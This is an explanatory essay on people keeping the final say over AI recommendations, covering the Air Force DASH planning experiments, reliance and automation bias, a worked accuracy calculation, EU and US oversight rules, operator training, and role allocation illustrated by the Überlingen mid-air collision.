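# Human final decisions when AI performs better: training, division of roles, accountability and joint practice

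## What it means to decide alongside a more capable system

In human-AI decision-making, an AI system supplies a recommendation, forecast or plan, and a person makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked suspicious spots, a pilot weighs a diversion that a flight computer suggests, or a staff officer picks among plans that a program has drafted. Researchers often treat this as a "judge-advisor system", with the person as judge and the AI as adviser. The arrangement becomes difficult when the AI is faster or more often right, because the person then makes the final decision on advice they may be unable to improve, and usually has to answer for the result.

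### The DASH 3 experiment

In September 2025 the US Air Force tested AI tools for military planning in Las Vegas, in the third of its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH 3). Six companies and one in-house Air Force team brought tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with them. They produced "courses of action", or outline plans for problems such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled navy ship. According to the Air Force's account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the tools produced plans in under a minute, and the best of them scored 97% for viability and tactical validity. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options were viable.

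The 97% figure is for the best tool alone, while the 48% figure covers all the human options together, so the two are not quite comparable. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that the company behind the winning tool had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents into a form its software could process. The people had the same briefing, about 20 pages long, and had to keep it in their heads.

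The organisers had also deliberately made the task hard for the people. They set problems outside the operators' normal training, allowed an hour, kept up the pressure, and replaced the familiar classified networks and data with unclassified approximations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The scenario was new to the tools too, but the 48% measures how people did at an unfamiliar job with unfamiliar materials, not how often planners succeed in their daily work.

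Ohlund added that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of the 13 steps that lead to an executable plan. One operator called some of the output "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, likewise argues from the planners' side that the effort was a two-week sprint, hardly a deployment, and that experienced people still had to finish the work.

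The previous experiment, DASH 2, had gone differently. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that AI tools wrote ten plans in roughly eight seconds while human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the AI plans would have worked. The faults were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. They also depended on small design choices. According to the Department of War, a single change to one algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

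In the same year, the same programme produced tools that were much faster but not reliably right, and then one that was both faster and better on the Air Force's measure. "Superior" therefore has to be defined for a particular task and set of conditions. The best DASH 3 tool was superior at drafting plans from clean data for a scenario that strained the people. The experiment did not test how it would perform with patchy intelligence and an enemy trying to deceive it.

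The published scores also did not show how well a planner and a tool perform together. DVIDS gives separate scores for machine plans and human plans, but none for plans that a person completed from a machine's draft. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the experiments, predicted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that human-machine teams would outperform any person or machine working alone. Researchers call this *synergy*, or complementarity, meaning that the pair does better than either member alone. If a doctor alone finds 80 tumours in 100, the software alone finds 90, and the doctor using the software finds 94, there is synergy. If they find 87 together, the doctor has done better than alone, but the pair has done worse than the software alone.

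### Trust and reliance

The *final decision* is the choice that takes effect, which a person makes or approves after the AI gives its output. If a scoring program proposes refusing a loan and a loan officer signs off on the refusal, the officer's approval is the final decision, even if it took four seconds.

*Reliance* means acting on the AI's output, a behaviour that an observer can count. *Trust* is an attitude, which researchers mostly measure by asking people about it. The two often occur together, but not always. A night-shift doctor may distrust a triage program and follow it anyway because no colleague is awake to ask. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust do not reveal whether people rely on AI at the right moments. For example, the Air Force reported that operators' trust in the tools rose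 steadily during DASH 3, but this does not show whether they had become any better at spotting a bad plan.

Reliance can fail in two ways. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice from an AI, as when a pharmacist dispenses a dose that the software miscalculated. *Under-reliance* is rejecting right advice, as when she overrides a correct warning about a drug interaction. *Calibrated reliance* is accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice often enough to do better than always accepting or always rejecting. The comparison with these fixed habits is needed because a pharmacist who accepts everything from an excellent program will have a good record without exercising any judgement.

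*Automation bias* is one route to over-reliance, in which a person uses an automated aid's output in place of their own checking and so inherits its mistakes. A radiologist makes an omission error if she passes over a visible tumour because the software marked nothing on the scan. She makes a commission error if the software marks a harmless shadow and she orders a biopsy she would otherwise have thought unnecessary.

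### A worked example: 1,000 decisions

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 1,000 two-way questions, such as whether to operate or wait. The person alone is right 75% of the time and the AI 90%. If their errors are independent, the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the person gets wrong than on any others. Both are then right in 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% of cases, and the other combinations can be calculated the same way.

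| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 675 | 75 | 750 |
| Person wrong | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

With only two possible answers, the person and the AI agree in 700 cases, the 675 where both are right and the 25 where both are wrong. Their shared answer is right 96% of the time, so agreement is usually a good reason for confidence. But in the 25 cases where both are wrong, nothing alerts anyone to the error, and choosing between the person's answer and the AI's cannot correct it because the answers are the same.

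That leaves 300 disagreements, the only cases where the person's final say can add value. The person should give way in the 225 where the AI is right and hold firm in the 75 where it is wrong. The two groups can look alike to the person, because in every case they have reached a view and the AI contradicts it.

Let *m* be the share of the 225 in which the person mistakenly overrides the AI, and *h* the share of the 75 in which they rightly override it. The number of correct final decisions is then

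675 + 225(1 − *m*) + 75*h*.

The AI alone gets 900 right. The person's final say beats that only if 75*h* is greater than 225*m*, that is, if *h* is more than three times *m*. When the two disagree, the odds are three to one that the AI is right, so overriding it improves results, on average, only when the override rests on a sign that is more than three times as common in cases where the AI is wrong as in cases where it is right. A commander who knows that a bridge collapsed an hour ago, and that the planning tool's map still shows it standing, has such a sign. A general feeling that the plan looks odd may or may not be one.

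| What the person does in the 300 disagreements | Right among the 225 | Right among the 75 | Right in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 0 | 75 | 750 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 112.5 | 37.5 | 825 |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 225 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides in 45 of the 75 and 45 of the 225 | 180 | 45 | 900 |
| Overrides in 45 of the 75 and 15 of the 225 | 210 | 45 | 930 |
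| Overrides in exactly the right cases | 225 | 75 | 975 |

The person in the fourth row catches 60% of the AI errors they could have caught, and wrongly overrides the AI in only 20% of the cases where it alone was right. Even with this seemingly good judgement, the result is no better than if the AI had decided alone. In this example, calibrated reliance and synergy both require getting more than 900 cases right.

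How often people follow the AI does not show which row they are in. Of two people who each override it 75 times, one might pick exactly the 75 cases where the AI alone is wrong and get 975 right, while the other picks 75 of the cases where the AI alone is right and gets 825. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a starker example, in which people follow an AI two times in three and the AI is right two times in three, so their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. This can mislead anyone judging a new interface or a training course. As Schoeffer et al. point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, people who merely follow the AI more often will tend to score higher without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. For example, people who move from the coin-tosser's row to the row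 of constant acceptance get 75 more decisions right, though they are no better at judging the AI's advice.

Experimenters therefore usually record the person's own answer first, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when the first answer and the advice conflict. In the 75 cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong, the person either keeps the right answer or abandons it. In the 225 cases where the AI is right and the person is wrong, the person either switches to the right answer or keeps the wrong one. When the two agree from the start, the scheme draws no conclusion about reliance, since the person might have ignored the AI. Other usage defines over-reliance simply as accepting wrong advice, which also includes the 25 cases where both are wrong.

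The example treats every error as equally serious, which no hospital would do. It also assumes that human and AI errors are independent, which they may not be in practice, since a blurred image can mislead both. If both were wrong in 60 cases, the person would have only 40 AI errors to correct, against 190 cases where they should defer to the AI, and the required ratio would rise from three to nearly five. If the person also got every question wrong that the AI did, they could correct none of its errors. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, also found in their own models of combined judgement that the more human and machine decisions coincide, the less room there is for the combination to outperform both.

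### Being right, feeling confident, feeling in control, being answerable

Much of the argument about human oversight conflates four things that the 1,000 cases help to distinguish. A decision is right if it fits the facts. Confidence is the person's belief that the decision is right, and it can be high in the 225 cases as easily as in the 75. It helps the person decide when to override only if it is reliably higher in the 75.

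The *sense of agency* is the feeling of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects. A driver has it when she turns the wheel and the car follows, and may lose some of it when lane-keeping software steers for her. In the example, someone who always keeps their own answer has full control and is right 750 times, while someone who always accepts the AI's answer is right 900 times but may feel that they are only approving its answers.

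*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to others and to bear consequences for it. A person has this duty even if they did not feel in charge of the decision. A surgeon who followed a program's recommendation still has to face any inquiry, and the person who accepted all 1,000 recommendations may have to answer for the AI's 100 errors.

Slight experimental evidence suggests that how people feel about working with an AI can differ from how well they do. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared people's reports of working with an AI with their actual performance. Those who felt more autonomous were a little less accurate and a little less prone to over-reliance (both correlations were −0.15). A sense of relatedness to the AI, which included trust in it, was associated with higher accuracy (0.26) and more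 over-reliance (0.22). How much people learned was unrelated to how competent they felt. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation between people, so these results do not show that feeling in control makes anyone worse. They do suggest that asking people how in control they feel is a poor substitute for checking whether their answers are correct.

### Four views and the questions that divide them

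People who accept most of the above still disagree about what to do. One view is that a person should keep the final decision and train for it until they know the system's weaknesses as well as their own. Much of that training depends on *outcome feedback*, which means learning the correct answer after each decision, as a radiologist does when the biopsy result comes back.

A rival view holds that the final say should go to whoever is more competent, person or AI. This is done through *role allocation*, which means settling in advance which decisions the person makes, which the AI makes, and who prevails when they disagree. The US Army's cyber command is working through a version of this. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, its commander said in October 2026 that his staff go task by task, asking what an AI agent may do alone and what a human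 should still check, though for now a human remains involved in every task. Another design is the *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI judge independently and a second person decides if they disagree. For example, a doctor and a program could each read skin images, with a second doctor called in only for the disputed ones.

Others think both proposals settle too much too early. They favour *co-learning*, in which a person and an AI system change their behaviour in response to each other over repeated joint work. For example, a dispatcher learns that the routing program underestimates traffic near the stadium, while the program adjusts to the detours she keeps making. A fourth group is suspicious of all such schemes. They say that human approval is often nominal because the person approving lacks the time, information or standing to refuse, and that the arrangement then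 mainly provides someone to blame.

These positions overlap in practice. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teams and concluded that teams work best when people form accurate expectations of the AI, change what they delegate as the task moves through its phases, and get cues that help them judge how much to rely on the AI without adding to their load. This conclusion combines elements of the first three views. However, the review did not grade the quality of the studies, and knowing what helps a team does not settle who should prevail in the 300 disagreements.

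What separates the views is mostly a set of expectations about evidence, and it comes down to four questions:

- Does a human final decision improve on the AI's own? In the worked example, this asks whether real people get past 900. If they seldom do, the case for dividing decisions by competence grows stronger.
- Does training teach people when to rely on AI, or does it only make them rely on it more, or less, across the board? The first view needs discernment to be teachable, and co-learning needs it to grow with shared practice.
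- When a decision is urgent, do confidence and the sense of control bear any relation to being right? If they do not, a person can feel fully in command of a decision that they have had no time to examine.
- Does accountability make decisions better, or does it only settle who bears the consequences? Defenders of the human final say often count on the former, and those who distrust nominal approval expect the latter.

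## The case for a trained person keeping the final say

People who want a trained person to keep the final decision can accept that the AI is right more often. They argue that better average accuracy does not settle who should decide, because somebody has to answer for the result, the AI may lack facts that a person has, an average hides unusual cases, and somebody must be able to stop a system that goes wrong.

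### Why authority should stay with a person

A hospital can ask a surgeon why she operated, and a medical board can take away her licence, but neither can hold a program to account in this way. The company that sold the program can pay damages, but its staff never met the patient. NATO's principles for military AI say that "clear human responsibility shall apply", a standard that The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, lists alongside American and British ones. US Senator Kirsten Gillibrand made the moral argument that "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm" in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

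This shows that a person must answer for the decision, but not that a person must approve every output. A commentary on autonomous weapons in War on the Rocks places human judgement in the decision to authorise force, before anyone deploys the weapon. It rejects the phrase "in the loop" because it implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. For example, a commander who fires a homing missile is accountable for it but doesn't steer it. The argument from accountability to a final say in every case also needs the premise that it is unfair to blame people for choices they had no chance to refuse. Critics of nominal approval share this premise but reach a very different conclusion.

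A simpler argument is that an AI's output cannot reflect a fact that nobody entered. War on the Rocks' *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* gives the example of an AI that finds a battalion of enemy vehicles in an image but does not identify the commander's reason for putting them there. The essay also predicts that algorithms will never understand which adversaries a country should defeat, and why. No experiment supports that prediction, but the argument does not depend on it. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she would rather have six good months than two years of treatment. Software that ranks treatments by expected survival may rank them perfectly and still not serve her aim. The doctor could enter her wishes, but somebody has to notice first that they matter.

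An average can hide poor performance on unusual cases. In the worked example, the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 decisions and the person in 750. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 patients have a rare condition that hardly appeared in the AI's training data, and the AI gets only 6 of them right. It must then get 894 of the other 980 right, or 91.2%, so the weakness barely shows in the overall 90%. If the person is as accurate with these patients as with others, they get 15 of the 20 right. If their errors are also independent of the AI's, only the person is right in 20 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 10.5 of these cases, and only the AI in 20 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 1.5. When the two disagree about one of these patients, the person is therefore seven times as likely as the AI to be right, whereas across all 1,000 cases the AI is three times as likely to be right.

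A person who decides those 20 cases alone and defers in all the others gets 894 + 15 = 909 right. The gain of nine depends on recognising the condition. If the person also mistakes 40 ordinary patients for rare ones and decides those cases alone, they lose about 6.5 correct decisions, which is most of the gain. If doctors can list the rare conditions beforehand, the hospital could reserve those patients for a person and leave the rest to the AI, so a general final say is most useful for the kinds of case that nobody thought to list.

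Finally, a failing system may keep producing outputs that look normal, for instance when a sensor has frozen or an enemy is feeding it false data. Someone needs the authority to stop it and needs to know what to do next. Like the argument from accountability, this supports human authority over the system more directly than it supports human approval of each output. A railway controller, for example, can have the power to halt every train without approving every signal.

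This case does not assume that an unprepared person helps. The *Mastering* essay concedes that human-machine teams often do worse than the AI alone, and warns that if this happens in war, commanders would have to choose between letting AI act without oversight and losing ground to opponents with fewer scruples. Training is meant to let them avoid that choice.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and many AI-based medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used solely for military purposes.

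Article 14 is about design. In the wording of 2024, the company that supplies a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
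- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority matters as much as skill, because a nurse who spots a wrong recommendation but needs a consultant's permission to override it does not have the final say. Neither article specifies a number of training hours, an examination or an acceptable error rate.

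The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, has postponed both duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

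The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it may limit the design duties because a product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. The provisions it can limit include Article 14 but not Article 26. Medical-device law might therefore replace part of the manufacturer's duty, while the hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers. For civil aviation, the Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

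Article 4, on "AI literacy", is broader because it covers AI systems in general, and it is the only one of the three duties that applies at the end of 2026. It originally obliged suppliers and users to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus has just weakened that duty. Suppliers and users now need only take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller firms and feedback that a stringent duty did not suit every kind of organisation.

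### What US military policy requires

The main American text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The department, now the Department of War, issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its central clause requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The 2023 update kept that phrase, and CNAS (2023), a Washington defence think tank, noted that changing it would have been very significant because American diplomats had based their position at the United Nations on it.

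The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected, so a person makes the final decision about the target. An operator-supervised weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it, but the operator can override it. This veto works only if the operator uses it in time. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these categories roughly to the popular terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". The directive also allows fully autonomous weapons, and the same War on the Rocks commentary points out that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

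The requirement therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgement is or who determines it. Other clauses listed by the Department of War are more definite. They require that weapons be proven under realistic conditions, and that those who authorise or operate them take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. These duties fall on people and can support a prosecution or a dismissal, but they do not specify how long an operator should spend on a target before approving it.

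The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. It therefore seems not to cover a planning tool like those in DASH 3, even if the tool's plan determines what gets bombed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should change so that software which merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right.

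The directive may change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, CSIS reports. The deadline was 3 September, but there was no public sign of a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force. Congress is considering whether to write parts of the directive into law through the annual defence authorisation bill, but NOTUS notes that the proposed text does not specify what the human judgement would look like. In mid-November, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that the House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212 and the Senate had not taken up its own. Both bills lapse if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027.

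Some civilian agencies have firmer rules that can still be waived. The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or denials of benefits, and requires human oversight of high-impact uses. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including the prohibitions, where the law and government-wide policy permit.

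### What a training programme would contain

These texts require competence but don't set out a course. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* comes closer. It recommends that operators learn the system's capabilities and limits as well as their own, and that they train and undergo evaluation continuously, as military aircrew do. This is advice from commentators, not a tested syllabus, but together with the abilities in Article 14 it suggests what a course would have to cover, for example for a staff officer learning to use a planning tool.

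She begins with what the developers built the tool for and how they tested it. The winning tool in DASH 3 worked on data that the company had cleaned and standardized. An officer who knows this will be more careful on a day when half the reports are missing. She also needs the error rates for different kinds of problem, not just the overall score, as the 20 rare patients illustrate.

Next she studies how the tool fails, ideally from a collection of its real mistakes, such as the ill-chosen sensors in DASH 2. She also studies how people fail. The *Miscalibration* article cites road-safety research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front, and argues that operators who know about this tendency can correct for it. The article says that awareness training has repeatedly worked on the roads, but whether it would work in a command post is an open question.

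The course should then teach her to check plans in a way that fits the time available. If a proper check takes two minutes per plan, checking the ten plans that the DASH 2 tools wrote in seconds takes 20 minutes, longer than the human staff needed to write three of their own. With less time, she might check only the plan she intends to use, and only the items in it that the tool most often gets wrong. With 30 seconds, she might confirm only that the map is current. The course should also teach her to recognise when she has no time for any useful check, because her signature then does not make the plan more accurate.

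The rules for overriding come from the same material. As the worked example showed, a trained person needs a sign that is far more common when the AI is wrong than when it is right before she overrides it. A course can teach her such signs in advance, such as an input she knows is out of date, a situation outside the tested range, or an aim that nobody gave the tool. The course should also settle what happens after an override, since rejecting a plan doesn't help without another to replace it. If she writes down her reason each time, her instructors can later check whether her signs were reliable.

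Last, she practises without the tool, so that she can still work when it fails and can form her own view to compare with its output. For example, US rules require airline pilots to complete "extended envelope training" in a flight simulator. They fly by hand at low speed and through instrument departures and arrivals, and keep control after losing reliable airspeed readings. They also recover from full stalls, bounced landings and upsets, in which the aircraft has pitched or banked far beyond its normal attitude. The airspeed exercise matters because autopilots tend to disconnect when the readings become unreliable. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying.

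The airline curriculum is far more definite than "necessary competence" because it names the manoeuvres, and an instructor can see whether a pilot performs them. But its purpose is narrower. It trains pilots to take over when the automation stops working, which is a different skill from noticing that a system that is still running has given bad advice in confident language.

### Teaching the reasoning or teaching the behaviour

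Instructors disagree about how to teach people to notice bad advice from an AI system. One approach is to show users how the system reasons. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a programme on "explainable AI" because it believed users need explanations to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. The other approach is to let users work with the system until they recognise its mistakes.

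The *Mastering* essay in War on the Rocks argues for putting prototypes into military exercises early, with precautions such as minimum distances between soldiers and robotic vehicles, instead of relying on the AI to explain its answers. It says experiments have repeatedly found that explanations make people defer to an AI more without making the team more accurate. One reason it gives is that people assume others are truthful unless they notice signs of deception, and an AI gives off none of the usual signs. The other is that an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, not how to reach the correct one. People who can't work out the answer will merely be impressed by the AI's apparent diligence, and those who can don't need the explanation.

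The second reason does not always hold, because many people who could not produce an answer can still check one. A commander may be unable to plan a route for 200 vehicles in ten minutes, but if the explanation relies on a road she knows is flooded, she can reject the route at once. Explanations will probably help when they reveal a premise that the user can check, and have little effect or do harm when they only make the answer sound better argued.

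People cannot learn to recognise failures they never see. If a fault affects 2% of outputs, a trainee who works through 100 random cases has a 13% chance of never seeing it (0.98^100). If it affects one output in 1,000, that chance is about 90%. Instructors therefore have to plant errors and tell trainees the true rates, or trainees may leave expecting too many mistakes and override good advice. Trainees also need to hear afterwards which outputs were wrong. This is easy with archived scans but hard in a war, where nobody finds out how the rejected plan would have gone. A software update can also make some of what trainees learned obsolete.

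A sensible course would probably explain the system's inputs and known limits, then drill people on its errors. Experiments can test whether either method makes people better at judging when to follow the AI, or only changes how willing they are to follow it.

### Requiring competence and producing it

The main objection to this view is that a rule can require a competent overseer without producing one. An organisation can appoint someone, show them an hour of slides and record that it has met its duty. The new Article 4 comes close to an admission of this, since it requires firms to support learning but states that they need not achieve any particular result.

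Evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. But four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The division that helps to teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations, including one to address the understaffing, but the auditors thought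 it unlikely to fill the vacancies.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The auditors also asked about responsible development in general, not the skill of individual operators, and the tenets were guidance in a memo, without the force of a department instruction. Still, a department that leaves seven of ten teaching posts empty is unlikely to be training many expert overseers.

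Defenders of the human final say can reply that this is an argument against vague rules and inadequate budgets, not against their principle. Aviation has shown that a regulator can specify the exercises, require a simulator and make airlines pay for both. Even a vague rule has some use, because an overseer legally entitled to training, authority and support can cite it when a manager tells her to approve faster. The *Miscalibration* article in War on the Rocks adds that an organisation should monitor its operators' performance as well as its AI's, which would replace the record of attendance with one of how well operators perform.

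That reply commits them to a test that some overseers will fail. A hospital could give a radiologist 200 archived scans with known outcomes, some with wrong AI advice, and count how often she rejects the advice when it is wrong and when it is right. The hospital can include as many AI errors as it likes, because the test compares two rates. To pass at the error rates in the worked example, she must reject wrong advice, in cases where her own first reading was correct, more than three times as often as she rejects right advice in favor of her own mistaken reading. If she still falls short after good training, her final say makes the readings less accurate, and its defenders have to justify it by accountability and the power to stop the system.

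## The case for dividing decisions by who performs better

The radiologist in that test has to judge, on each scan, whether a system that is usually right has made a mistake. Supporters of role allocation want to spare her this by having the hospital settle beforehand who decides what. She would still need to read scans well, but her skill at judging the software's advice would matter much less.

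A person can be good at a task and still be poor at judging when an adviser is wrong about it. A hospital with results from thousands of past scans can measure, without time pressure, whether radiologists or the program do better on each kind of case. A radiologist whose reading differs from the program's has only that scan and the two readings to go on.

### Ways to divide the work

The simplest way to divide decisions is by task. For example, software might draft military plans while a commander chooses the aim and authorises force. This division is easy to explain and enforce, but a single task, such as reading a scan, can include both obvious cases and very hard ones.

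An organisation can instead divide a task by case, so that the AI decides the cases it handles well and passes on the others. Suppose the AI in the worked example, which gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right, can identify 200 hard cases. It gets 140 of these right (70%) and 760 of the other 800 (95%). If it passes the 200 to a person who gets 75% of them right, the total rises to 760 + 150 = 910. But cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for people too. If the person gets only 65% of them right, the total is 890, which is lower than if the AI had decided every case. The benefit therefore depends on how accurate people are on the cases the AI passes on, which cannot be inferred from their average accuracy.

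In a milder version, the person keeps every decision but the AI gives advice on only some of them. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed data from 455 people who made eight personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and the AI withheld advice on two decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance of that final advice was 38.2% in the first group and 53.3% in the second. Among everyone else it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

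The experimenters never gave wrong advice, so they did not test whether people became better at spotting errors. They also counted a switch between two equally good options as acceptance. The result suggests that confident people take more notice of an adviser who does not comment on everything. But the experimenters withheld advice at random, so the result does not show that an AI can pick the right moments to withhold it.

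Two other divisions deal with moments of conflict. The first is by time, so that a person decides when there are minutes left and a machine acts when there are only seconds. The second is a rule for who prevails, or how to break the tie, when the two disagree. Aviation uses both, and adopted one of its rules worldwide after a disaster.

### Collision avoidance in the air

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) in case air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains how it works. The unit in each aircraft sends radio signals to the transponders of other aircraft nearby and uses the replies to calculate their position, altitude and closing speed. It then estimates how many seconds remain until each one is at its closest.

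If two aircraft are on course to pass too close, TCAS gives two levels of warning. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a "traffic advisory" when they are less than 48 seconds from passing. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet, because the display is too imprecise to steer by. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Each crew should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds, without first asking the controller.

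TCAS follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, so engineers can test it more thoroughly than most AI systems. But pilots, like many people who use AI, receive advice they have no time to check.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller on duty in Zurich had to keep moving between two radar monitors ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone system.

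The FAA's timeline covers less than a minute:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both aircraft |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent while the controller is busy at the other monitor |
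| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Boeing's pilot switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the advisory and descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot objected that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The controller then told them the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, to the right, although the crew had earlier seen it on their display approaching from the left.

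*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, listed the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against the advisory as immediate causes. It also found that the international and national rules on TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on clear American guidance to follow the advisory. Each crew therefore did what its procedures required. If both had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended.

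The investigators concluded that a resolution advisory has the highest priority, because TCAS issues one only when the controller's separation of the aircraft has failed or is inadequate, and checking with the controller could use up the time left to avoid a collision. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets flight procedures, later stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once pilots report an advisory, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they say the conflict is over.

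This is a good case for settling authority in advance, because the Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds to choose between two sources and no way to find out which was better informed. The rule also makes each crew predictable to the other, a benefit that a doctor reading a scan alone would not get from a similar rule.

The same accident shows how dividing authority can do harm. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on his display and tried three times to phone Zurich. The rules required him to coordinate first with the controller responsible for that airspace, whom he could not reach, so he had no authority to broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency. Any allocation therefore needs an exception for when the person or machine in charge has stopped responding.

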